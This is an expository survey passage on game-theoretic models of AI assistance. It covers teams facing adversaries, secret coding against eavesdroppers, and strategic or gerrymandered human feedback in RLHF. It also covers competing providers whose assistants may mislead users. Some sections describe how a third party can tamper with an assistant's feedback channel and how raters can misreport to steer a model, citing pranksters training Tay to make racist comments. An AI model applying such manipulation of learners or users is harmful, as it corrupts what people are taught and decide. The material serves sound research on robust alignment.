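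This solution is a team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation. The team draws a joint plan at random before the game, no other joint plan would do better against the adversary, and the adversary can't gain by changing its policy. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Bongo and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar game in which both teammates must match the adversary, and the values are again 1/4 and 1/2.

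Basilico and colleagues show that in one-shot games with n players, including the adversary, and m actions each, a shared coin can multiply the team's payoff by up to m^(n−2). This bound is 2 in this example, but with ten actions each it would be 10 for two teammates and 100 for three.

Without the shared coin, it also matters who commits first. If the adversary commits to its probabilities first, its best choice is even odds, and the teammates can both go left and win half the time. If the team commits first, it wins only a quarter of the time. In a zero-sum game between two players these values would be equal, and the shared coin makes them equal here too.

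### Teaching in front of an adversary

The next example turns a signalling game from *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) into a teaching problem. A prize lies on the left or the right with equal probability. The human knows where it is and calls out "left" or "right", which everybody hears. The assistant then digs on one side while the adversary blocks one side. The team gets 1 if the assistant digs where the prize is and the adversary blocks the other side, and 0 otherwise.

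Without an adversary, the human would call out the prize's location and the team would always get 1. But an honest call gives the team 0 if the adversary is listening, because the adversary blocks the side with the prize.

Suppose that after the call both listeners believe that the prize is on the left with probability b, and the assistant digs left with probability x. The team wins with probability xb if the adversary blocks right and (1 − x)(1 − b) if the adversary blocks left. The assistant does best to make the two equal by choosing x = 1 − b, which gives

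b(1 − b)

The more likely the left side is to be the correct one, the less often the assistant should dig there, because the adversary will usually block it. If the human says nothing, the probability b that the left side is correct stays at 1/2, and the team gets 1/4.

The same function, p(1 − p), appeared in the two-column game between an attacker and a defender. It is concave, so even a vague public hint lowers the team's average payoff. The table shows the payoff for calls of different accuracy, and a call that is true half the time is no better than making no call.

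| How often the call is true | No adversary | Adversary hears the call | Adversary can't hear the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

As in the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human and the assistant share a reward, which gives the human an incentive to teach. Here, that incentive also depends on who else is observing the human.

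The team can get 0.50 even if the adversary hears the human's call. Before the game, the human and the assistant secretly flip a coin. The human calls out the true side on heads and the opposite side on tails. The assistant can decode the call, but the adversary hears "left" equally often wherever the prize is. No plan can do better, because an adversary who blocks a side at random will stop even a fully informed team half the time.

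### Keeping the code secret

With two unlabelled buttons, the human and the assistant only had to agree on a code. Against an adversary, they also have to keep it secret and change it often. If the adversary sees where the prize was after each round, it can tell after one round whether the calls are reversed, so the team needs a new coin flip for every prize.

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes two ways for teammates to coordinate. A communication device gives them private recommendations during the game, while a correlation device does so only beforehand. The paper treats the correlation device as weaker because it can't react to what happens during play. In the prize game, both devices give 1/2.

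Programs can learn to coordinate using a shared random signal. In Celli and colleagues' method, a program draws one of several equally likely signals before each game and shows it to both teammates. The signals have no meaning at first, but both teammates' policies take them as input, so training can associate each signal with a joint plan. The trained teams came close to the best correlated play in games where earlier deep learning methods had failed to coordinate.

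A team can also do without a secret code if the assistant and the adversary see different things. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, study an agent that tries to make its goal clear to a friend while hiding it from an adversary. In their example, factories A and B each have two packages, and a truck delivers two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. The friend can see which factory a package comes from, but the adversary can't. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend still has four possible pairs to consider. If it loads both from factory A, the friend knows the pair, while the adversary still has to consider all six.

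Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by

(goals the adversary considers possible − goals the friend considers possible) / (all goals − 1)

The second plan scores (6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1, the maximum. As in CIRL, a friend infers a goal from behaviour, but here neither observer acts. The score therefore measures how much each observer knows, but not how useful that knowledge is. The agent also has to know exactly what both observers can see.

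### A coordinator with an opponent

To find the best correlated plan in larger games, Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) extended the coordinator of Nayyar and colleagues to teams with an opponent (*A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games*). Their algorithm replaces each team member's decision with a prescription from the coordinator. The adversary's decisions stay the same, and the adversary sees the resulting actions but not the prescriptions.

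In the prize game, the coordinator has four prescriptions for the human: call out the true side, call out the opposite side, always say "left", or always say "right". After the call, the coordinator tells the assistant where to dig. Its best strategy is to flip a coin between the first two prescriptions. The coordinator knows which one it chose, so it can infer the prize's location from the call, while the adversary still considers both sides equally likely.

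The converted game is a two-player zero-sum game between the coordinator and the adversary. Carminati and colleagues prove that its Nash equilibria correspond to the team-maxmin equilibria with correlation of the original game. Standard methods for such games, such as counterfactual regret minimisation, can therefore be used. This method plays the game against itself many times and shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds.

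In an ordinary CIRL game, the coordinator never needs to randomise, so the human and assistant only have to agree on its policy. With an adversary, the coordinator usually has to randomise, so they must also make its random choices together beforehand. They must keep those choices secret, though the policy itself can be public.

### Why the coordinator's game is so large

As in a CIRL game, the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the private information. If a poker player holds one of eight cards and can bet or pass, the coordinator has 256 prescriptions to choose from. These choices multiply over the course of a game, so the converted game can be exponentially larger than the original. If the teammates all see the same outside events, its size grows only in proportion to the original game. CIRL doesn't meet this condition because only the human sees θ.

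Carminati and colleagues tested their conversion on small versions of poker in which a team of two or three colludes against one opponent. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card and there is a single round of betting. Leduc poker adds a public card and a second round. In one Leduc game, the team had about 10³²⁰⁰ joint plans. The coordinator's game, reduced without losing information, had 222 million nodes, which is far fewer but still a lot for such a simple game.

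To shrink the games further, the researchers left out every prescription that gave the same action for all cards. This made the solver more than ten times faster in a Leduc game, but across eleven Kuhn and Leduc games it lowered the team's payoff by about 0.08 on average and by 0.37 in the worst case. The missing prescriptions resemble silence in the prize game, because the opponent learns nothing about a player's card from a bet that doesn't depend on it.

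Much of the remaining size comes from repetition. In the coordinator's game, two situations count as different if different prescriptions led to them, even if the coordinator considers the same things possible in both. Carminati and colleagues (2026) merge such situations, which produces a team belief DAG, a graph in which different paths can lead to the same point but no path returns to an earlier one. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm introduced an earlier version in *Team Belief DAG* (2022). The table gives sizes for Kuhn poker with two teammates and one opponent.

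| Cards in the deck | Original game (nodes) | Coordinator's game (nodes) | Team's compact graph (connections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 151 | 2,119 | 918 |
| 4 | 601 | 45,049 | 6,711 |
| 6 | 3,001 | 6,768,601 | 336,944 |
| 8 | 8,401 | 617,929,873 | 15,564,765 |

If the original game has N nodes and at most b actions at each decision, the compact graph has at most

N(b + 1)^(k+1)

connections. Here k is the information complexity, which measures how differently informed the teammates are. It counts the private situations they might be in, given what the whole team knows. In the prize game k is 3, two for the human (one per location) and one for the assistant. By the same count, a CIRL pair facing an adversary would have a k of one more than the number of possible goals. The length of the game no longer appears in the exponent, but the number of goals does. Under a standard assumption about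 computation, no method can avoid exponential growth in k in the worst case, even for a team without an adversary.

The experiments are consistent with this. In a Leduc game with a k of 4, the new method built the graph and solved the game in 43 seconds. The best earlier method, which starts with a few joint plans and keeps adding better ones, hadn't finished after six hours. In Kuhn poker with 12 cards, where k is 24, the new method ran out of memory, while the earlier one took 1.4 seconds.

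### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

For two players in a one-shot zero-sum game, linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) proves that when an uncoordinated team faces one adversary, finding an approximate equilibrium is complete for CLS, a class of problems that a computer can solve by taking small improving steps, though possibly a very large number of them. The difficulty arises when the error has to be extremely small. For moderate errors, the paper's method is reasonably fast.

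The problem becomes harder if the adversary has a partner, such as an intruder with an AI assistant. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that the problem is PPAD-complete even with two players on each side, and so is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with arbitrary payoffs. This holds even if the solution is allowed a moderate error.

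These results are about finding any Nash equilibrium, and the algorithm might return the one in which all three players go left. Finding the team's best guaranteed payoff is a different problem. The shared coin raises that payoff and also makes the best plan easier to compute. In a one-shot game with a fixed number of teammates, linear programming finds the best correlated plan in polynomial time, but finding the best plan without correlation is NP-hard.

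Both versions are hard in games with several steps. The table combines the results of Anagnostides et al. (2023, 2026) and Carminati et al. (2026).

| What the team looks for | Against one adversary | Against another team |
|---|---|---|
| Any Nash equilibrium, one-shot game | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Team-maxmin with correlation, several steps | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Team-maxmin without correlation, several steps | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

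A computer could solve a Δ₂ᴾ problem in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP problems. Most computer scientists believe this wouldn't be enough for the hardest Σ₂ᴾ problems.

### When a third party alters the signals

The adversary in the prize game can only listen. An adversary who can alter the human's signals can teach the assistant the wrong goal, and the secret coin doesn't prevent this. If the adversary swaps "left" and "right" in every signal, the assistant digs on the wrong side whichever code is in use, so the adversary doesn't need to know the code.

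A larger pool of possible code words would help. Suppose the human and the assistant secretly pick two of eleven words at random, one for each side. An adversary who hears one of them and substitutes another has a one in ten chance of choosing the word with the opposite meaning. Otherwise the assistant receives a word that isn't in the code, so it knows somebody has interfered and can ask again.

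Ordinary feedback, such as a correction or a rating, contains no secret code. The assistant then has to allow for tampering in its beliefs, and it matters a great deal whether the tampering affects each message separately. Suppose the human always tells the truth, both sides are equally likely at first, and the assistant receives "left" three times. If a third party reverses each message independently with probability 0.05, the odds in favour of left are

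0.95³ : 0.05³ = 6,859 : 1

If there is instead a 5 per cent chance that a third party controls the whole channel and reverses everything, the odds are only 19 to 1, and they stay there however many messages arrive. A second channel with an independent 5 per cent risk would raise the odds to 361 to 1 if it agreed with the first. An assistant that ignores tampering would be certain after a single message.

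Tampering also means the human no longer knows what the assistant has seen, so the reduction to a single planning problem fails. The assistant could repeat its instructions back, but this would help only over a channel that the third party doesn't control.

A strategic adversary would also choose when to act, like the attacker who saved a secret for the last round. Someone who controls a feedback channel can pass on every message faithfully until an important one arrives, so a long record of accurate feedback is weak evidence that the channel is safe.

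## Several humans teaching one assistant

People can have reasons to mislead an assistant even when none of them is an intruder. If one member of a household wants mostly soup and another mostly salad, each may exaggerate when showing their shared assistant what to cook. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extended CIRL to such cases.

A multi-principal assistance game has one assistant and N humans (the "principals"), each with a private reward function Rᵢ. In the version that the paper analyses most closely, each human first demonstrates a trajectory τᵢ, a sequence of states and actions lasting T steps. The assistant watches all the demonstrations and then produces a trajectory τ of its own, which should maximise

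W(R₁(τ), …, R_N(τ))

W is a social aggregate, a rule that combines everyone's rewards into one number. It could pick the lowest reward, for instance, but Fickinger and colleagues mostly use the sum.

The assistant maximises W, but human i only wants Rᵢ(τ) to be high. The players no longer share a payoff, so a coordinator can't plan for them all. An instructive demonstration from a single human helps the assistant learn the true goal, but when there are several humans, a demonstration can also lead the assistant away from what the others want.

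### Pulling the average

Suppose an assistant divides its day between the kitchen and the garden. Two humans demonstrate how they would divide theirs, and the assistant averages their kitchen shares to set its own. Human 1 wants the assistant in the kitchen 30% of the time, and human 2 wants it there 70% of the time. Each cares only about how close the assistant comes to their own ideal.

If both are honest, the assistant spends half its time in the kitchen. But human 1 can do better. If human 2 demonstrates d₂, human 1 would like to demonstrate

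d₁ = 2 × 0.3 − d₂

For d₂ = 0.7 this is −0.1, so the best possible demonstration is 0, which lowers the average to 0.35. Human 2 would now like to demonstrate 1.4 but can go no higher than 1, so demonstrates 1. Neither human can then gain by changing their demonstration alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the assistant is back at 0.5.

The exaggerations happened to cancel out. If human 2's ideal is 0.9 instead, honest averaging gives 0.6. But human 2 was already demonstrating the maximum, so the demonstrations are still 0 and 1 and the result is still 0.5. The assistant can't tell the two households apart, even if it knows everybody exaggerates.

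Using the median instead can remove the reason to exaggerate. With ideals of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.6. The third human can't raise it by demonstrating 1, and can only lower it, by demonstrating less than 0.6. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, conclude that the median performs better overall than the average at combining people's judgements. They also show that medians of linked quantities may be inconsistent. If three people want to divide the assistant's time among three rooms as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the median for every room is 0.3, which leaves a tenth of its time unassigned.

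The median also relies on each human having one ideal outcome and liking others less the further they are from it. But someone might want either a full-time cook or a full-time gardener, and have no use for an assistant who splits its time between the two. Fickinger and colleagues expect real reward functions to have several peaks like this.

### Gibbard's theorem

A procedure is straightforward if every human has a dominant strategy, meaning a demonstration that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the others demonstrate. Averaging is not straightforward, because human 1's best demonstration is 0.5 if human 2 demonstrates 0.1 but 0 if human 2 demonstrates 0.7.

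In 1978, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that very few procedures are straightforward, even if they may use chance. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to any procedure that turns demonstrations into a trajectory for the assistant. If such a procedure is straightforward, it must be a lottery over procedures of two kinds. In a duple procedure, only two trajectories are possible, as when a household can vote only for soup or salad. In a unilateral procedure, one human chooses from a fixed set of options, which may themselves be lotteries, and the assistant ignores everyone else.

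The theorem covers demonstrations that are "versatile", which roughly means they are dominant for some reward functions and stay dominant if the rewards change slightly. It also assumes the humans care only about what the assistant does afterwards.

One straightforward procedure is to pick a household member at random and cook what that person demonstrated. Nobody gains by lying, and everybody has a chance of getting their way. But the assistant never cooks a dish that is everyone's second choice and nobody's first. Fickinger and colleagues consider none of the straightforward procedures acceptable.

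### How to compute a misleading demonstration

A procedure that people can manipulate in principle might still be safe if finding the right lie takes too much computation. Fickinger and colleagues show that this doesn't protect a common form of inverse reinforcement learning. The assistant pools all the demonstrations and fits a single reward function to them, using the maximum-entropy method from the grid-world experiment on teaching. If φ(τ) adds up the features along a path, the best-fitting reward satisfies

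E[φ(τ)] = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(τᵢ)

so the paths that the assistant expects have the same features, on average, as the demonstrations. A human who wants the assistant's features to be φ* should therefore aim for

φ(τᵢ) = Nφ* − Σⱼ≠ᵢ φ(τⱼ)

This is the formula from the averaging example, extended to more features. It may be impossible to match the target exactly, but a computer can find the closest possible demonstration by working with the frequencies of each state and action at each time step. These frequencies obey linear equations, because the frequency of entering a state must equal the frequency of leaving it. Standard algorithms can minimise the squared distance to the target under these constraints in polynomial time.

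The method requires the human to know the other demonstrations. It also targets the average features instead of the assistant's eventual behaviour. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) describe the method's results as approximate best responses.

The workshop paper reports a test on a 5 × 6 grid, with three features and 40 time steps, in which human 2's best demonstration depended on human 1's weights on the features. Human 2's own weights were (0.9, 1, 0) in both cases, and human 2 also cared about the reward of the demonstration itself. When human 1's weights were (1, 0, 0), human 2 did best by demonstrating honestly, but when they were (0, 0, 1), human 2 did better with a different path, which changed the reward the assistant inferred and the route it took.

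### When lying has a cost

The way out that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to learn from demonstrations that matter to the people giving them. They call such a procedure "collegial", because the humans do a substantial part of the work themselves. Human i now maximises

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(τ)]

where β is the weight of the demonstration relative to the assistant's later work. (It is unrelated to the β that measures human rationality.) A cook who has to eat the demonstrated meal pays for pretending to like salad.

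In a simple example, three people choose among three dishes by plurality vote, with ties broken at random, and each person's rewards for the dishes add up to 1. Suppose the other two vote for your second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to you on average. Voting for your second choice makes it win, so you do better by lying if that dish is worth more than 1/3 to you. This is true of one third of all possible reward functions.

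With β = 1, you also eat a portion of the dish you vote for. If your rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, lying gains you 0.4 − 0.33 = 0.07 but loses you 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so you vote honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the manipulable share falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β) for any β. The share is 1.6 per cent at β = 10 and never reaches zero.

It can reach zero if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. In that case, the paper states that every procedure is straightforward when β > M. A dishonest demonstration loses at least one point, which counts β times, and the idea is that the assistant's response can make up for at most M.

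This works if the assistant acts only once. But M limits the reward for a single step, so over T steps the assistant can change a person's total by as much as MT. Suppose five people each demonstrate ten meals, and the assistant then cooks the most frequent dish ten times, breaking ties at random. Two people demonstrate only salad and two only stew. The fifth gets 2 from each soup, 1 from each stew and nothing from salad, so M = 2. We set β = 3. The table shows the fifth person's payoff.

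| Demonstration | From the demonstration | From the assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten soups (honest) | 3 × 20 = 60 | 5 on average | 65 |
| Nine soups and one stew | 3 × 19 = 57 | 10 | 67 |

Lying benefits the liar even though β is greater than M. The stronger condition β > MT does cover every procedure, and here it requires β to exceed 20.

For rewards that aren't whole numbers, the paper's condition is β > M/g, where g is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. If rewards go up to 1 and the two best options differ by 0.01, β has to exceed 100. For tasks with several steps, this bound also needs correcting, because the total rewards of two demonstrations can be closer together than any two single rewards.

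These conditions are hard to meet, because people usually teach a machine so that it will do most of the work, and β is then small. Somebody who demonstrates for a week and then uses the assistant for a year has a β of about 1/52. In the paperclip game, the human made two items and the assistant made up to 90. In the paper's grid world, human 2 became honest only when β exceeded about 100, and the sum of the humans' rewards then rose considerably.

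The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, as the voting example shows. Designers can also raise β by letting people operate the machine for longer. Fickinger and colleagues prove in the workshop paper that one form of plurality voting becomes straightforward if each person takes more than 2C/ε turns before the machine acts once, where C limits the rewards and ε is the minimum gap between a person's best and second-best option. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is more than 20 turns each.

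Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. That would probably have stopped the pranksters. But people at work also hide tastes they really have, and in the model, the only drawback of a demonstration is the reward the person forgoes.

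### What honest demonstrations leave out

Even honest demonstrations may not reveal the best compromise. In an example from the paper, three actions are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one human and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The second action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither human would demonstrate it.

Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which the humans take turns and receive a reward only for actions they haven't chosen before. Since they prefer to be rewarded early, they choose actions in order from best to worst. Each human's first choice gets 1 point, their second 1/2, their third 1/3, and so on. The assistant then chooses an action at random, half the time with equal probabilities and half the time in proportion to the actions' total points. With m actions, the humans' highest possible total utility is at most on the order of √(m log m) times what this procedure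 achieves on average.

In the three-action example, the procedure picks the compromise only about 30 per cent of the time. It uses the order of each person's preferences but not their strength, and the order would be the same if the middle action were worth 0.1 to each human.

### Raters who want to steer a language model

Raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) face similar incentives. A rating usually has no direct consequences for the rater, so β is close to zero. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k raters who each value responses by a weighted sum of known features. A method is strategyproof if rating by one's true weights is a dominant strategy.

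Suppose response A has features (½, ½) and response B has (¾, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. A is worth ½ to each rater, while B is worth ¾ to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2, so a method that maximises the sum of their rewards picks A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's apparent total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the method picks B. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for a method that maximises the lowest reward.

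A single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the value. In the paper's worst case, the rater claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about but that accompanies the rater's favourite response. This works because the other raters have weak preferences and the method allows one person to report a very strong one.

Strategyproof methods have a different problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to show that, with k raters, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. The second choice has a total value of almost 10. A strategyproof method can only follow individual raters or choose between two preset responses, so if there are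 many possible second choices, it will almost always end up with a total of about 1.

The paper's remedy is to estimate each rater's weights separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. It escapes the 1/k limit by assuming that the assistant can adjust each feature independently of the others. With d features and n comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most an amount of order √(d/n) by lying, and the method falls short of the best average reward by an amount of order

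√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

apart from logarithmic factors and factors that measure how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With 100 raters and ten features, the second term drops below 1 only after each rater has made 100,000 comparisons, if the constants are 1.

The first term also depends on the median being close to the average. If nine in ten raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the rest give it 2, the average is 0.11 but the median is −0.1. The method then pushes the feature in the wrong direction, however many raters there are. The paper contains no experiments.

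Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify a larger family of strategyproof methods for models that choose between two options. If each query is decided by a separate vote that counts only which option each person prefers, nobody gains by exaggerating. One such method is to answer each query as a randomly drawn person would, and a single model that answers with the right probabilities can reproduce this method's average effects.

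Ordinary RLHF provably works like this method if the raters make no errors. When raters are noisy, they can again benefit from exaggerating their preferences. For example, a rater who slightly prefers one response might honestly choose it 60 per cent of the time, but can gain influence by choosing it every time.

Their result concerns a model that reproduces the raters' choice frequencies. Training a model towards the single highest-scoring response creates another incentive. The learned scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, which gives a response one point for every alternative that a rater places below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how this can lead raters to misreport. Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. All five think C is the worst, but if the two rank A below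 C, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss in total welfare can be arbitrarily large for every method that follows a randomly drawn person, because a nearly indifferent majority can outvote a minority with a lot at stake. They then compared methods on four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. The random-person method lost only a limited part of the highest possible total welfare in all four datasets. The calculations used the choices as people had made them, so they measure the welfare lost by using a strategyproof method but not how much people would lie under other methods.

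### Choosing who rates what

Whoever decides which rater judges which items can skew the result even if every rater is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two truthful raters. Alice tends to judge health advice as unsafe, and Bob tends to judge political answers as unsafe. Giving Alice the health advice and Bob the political answers produces more "unsafe" labels than the reverse, although both raters do the same amount of work.

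The researchers simulated a collector who used people's past judgements to choose which new items each person rated. The collector had to keep each person's workload and the number of raters per item the same. In one test on chatbot safety, the trained model labelled 72 per cent of new items unsafe, compared with 16 per cent when the assignments ignored past judgements. The effect was much smaller in other tests, and in one it was not clearly different from zero. On videos of road hazards, the collector could move the model's average score by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. Fixing some of the assignments in advance, by a rule that ignores judgements, reduced the collector's influence on the video scores.

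### Which aggregate should the assistant maximise?

Even if the assistant knew everyone's true rewards, it would still need a way to aggregate them, and reasonable methods give different results. In this example, three people will share one dish.

| Dish | Rewards of the three people | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 14, 4, 2 | **20** | 112 | 2 |
| Soup | 0, 8, 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
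| Stew | 6, 6, 4 | 16 | **144** | 4 |
| Salad | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

Pizza has the highest sum, stew the highest product and salad the highest minimum. Soup beats every other dish by two votes to one and wins the Borda count.

The main argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. On this view, giving up a large benefit to one person for a smaller benefit to another is a net loss. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and somebody has to put different people's rewards on a common scale.

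Those who would maximise the lowest reward, or set a minimum that nobody may fall below, object that a high total doesn't compensate the people who lose. In the data on chatbot responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that maximising the sum left some people worse off than a model that answers at random. A minimum prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because satisfying a few people meant lower rewards for everyone else. Defenders of the sum can cite that loss as a reason to reject a minimum, while defenders of a minimum would reply that it is meant to protect such people.

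The product, known as Nash welfare, is a compromise between these positions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the first has the higher product.

Voting rules avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Supporters of the Borda count value responses that are broadly acceptable, while critics say that it rewards blandness. Adding paraphrases of one answer can also change the Borda scores of the others. A maximal lottery is instead a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in a majority comparison. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery gives each of the three some chance of being chosen.

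Halpern and colleagues also give a welfare argument for maximal lotteries. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and raters are Boltzmann-rational with a large parameter η. Choosing the Borda winner can then yield a total reward about η times lower than the best, or possibly worse, while a maximal lottery's total is lower by a factor of at most about η/2. No method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a smaller factor.

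The available data also limit the choice. If half the raters prefer A and half prefer B, they may all be nearly indifferent or split into two camps with strong opposing views. The sum treats these cases alike, but the product and the minimum don't. One comparison per rater can't distinguish the cases, though two are enough under mild conditions. Another response to disagreement is to train separate models for different groups, or to give each human their own assistant.

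*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that designers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. The right method also depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have the authority to decide. If five doctors disagree about a dose, their answers are evidence about a fact, and a designer might give the best-informed doctor more weight. If five neighbours disagree about a shared garden, it would be harder to justify giving one of them more weight for being better informed.

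*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that ratings often don't express a preference at all. It argues that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings, for example by looking at how consistent each person's attitudes are.

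## Several misaligned assistants competing for one user

A doctor who consults an AI model about a patient knows she wants the best treatment but doesn't know which drug that is. The company that built the model may want to sell her its own drug. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether she can still get good advice if several such companies compete to influence her.

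The model reverses two features of CIRL, in which the assistant shares the human's goal but has to infer it. The companies may already know the user's goal, but the model assumes that their own goals differ from hers. Their assistants also have information about the world that she lacks, and the problem is getting the companies to share it.

### A game with several leaders

A provider is a company that trains and deploys an assistant. Each provider i has a utility Uᵢ(a, y) that depends on the user's action a and the state of the world y, and the user has her own utility u(a, y). Providers care about what the user does, not about whether she uses their product. The game has five steps:

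1. All providers commit at the same time to conversation rules. A rule determines the assistant's next message, possibly at random, from what the assistant has observed and the conversation so far.
2. The user sees these rules and decides how to question the assistants and how to act on their answers.
3. Nature draws the state, the user's private observation and an observation that all the assistants share.
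4. The user talks with each assistant separately for a fixed number of rounds.
5. She acts, and everybody receives their utility.

Committing to a rule represents training a model and releasing it with fixed weights. The providers are playing a multi-leader Stackelberg game, in which each must anticipate the other providers' rules and the user's response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium among the providers.

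With one provider and one message, the game becomes Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The provider chooses what to reveal to steer the user's belief, much as the attacker did in Aumann and Maschler's games. A user facing a single provider may learn little of value. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a user who guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions and an assistant that gains from every "yes". If the assistant uses the rule that is best for itself, the user gets at most 1.5 times as many answers right as she would without the assistant. If the questions are independent, she gets no more right than she would alone.

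### Biases that cancel out

Collina and colleagues' main assumption is the market alignment condition. It requires weights wᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1 and a constant c such that

| Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every action a and state y

In words, some weighted average of the providers' utilities, shifted by a constant, is always within ε of the user's utility. No single provider's utility has to be close to hers, and nobody has to know the weights.

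In one of the paper's examples, drug companies build models that advise doctors. Suppose there are three companies and three drugs, A, B and C. The right drug for a patient is worth 6 points to the doctor, and a wrong one is worth 4. Each company values the patient's health as much as the doctor does, but gets 3 extra points if she prescribes its drug. The table shows the payoffs for a patient who needs drug A.

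| Prescription | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Company C | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Drug B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Drug C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Companies B and C would both rather sell this patient the wrong drug. But the companies' average payoff is always 1 point above the doctor's, so the condition holds with equal weights, c = −1 and ε = 0.

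### Why the companies end up telling the truth

Suppose 40 per cent of patients need drug A, 30 per cent need B and 30 per cent need C. Without advice, the doctor prescribes A to everybody and averages 4.8 points. Now she tests the three assistants and signs a contract with the company whose assistant gives her the best results.

| What the assistants do | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Company C |
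|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reveal nothing | 4.8 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| The chosen one names the right drug | 6 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Company A would like all the assistants to reveal nothing. But company B gains 2.1 points by offering an honest assistant, which the doctor will choose, and company A can't prevent it.

The companies' payoffs always add up to three times the doctor's payoff, plus 3. With honest advice, the total is 21. If the doctor averages less than 6, the total is below 21, so at least one company is getting less than it would from honest advice. That company can gain by offering an honest assistant, so the situation isn't an equilibrium.

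The general proof uses the same argument. Let u* be the utility the user would get from a single, perfectly aligned assistant. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the rule that such an assistant would follow. Taking the weighted average of these conditions and replacing the providers' average utility with the user's, at a cost of at most ε on each side, gives

u(equilibrium) + ε ≥ u* − ε

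so the user gets at least u* − 2ε. The averaging works only if the switch has the same result whichever provider makes it. This is automatic if the user picks a single assistant, because she will pick the helpful one and ignore the rest. If she combines advice from all of them, it needs an extra assumption. The paper proves three theorems, each for a different kind of user.

| How the user behaves | Extra assumption | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
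|---|---|---|
| Questions all assistants and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned assistant could teach her the best action | u* − 2ε |
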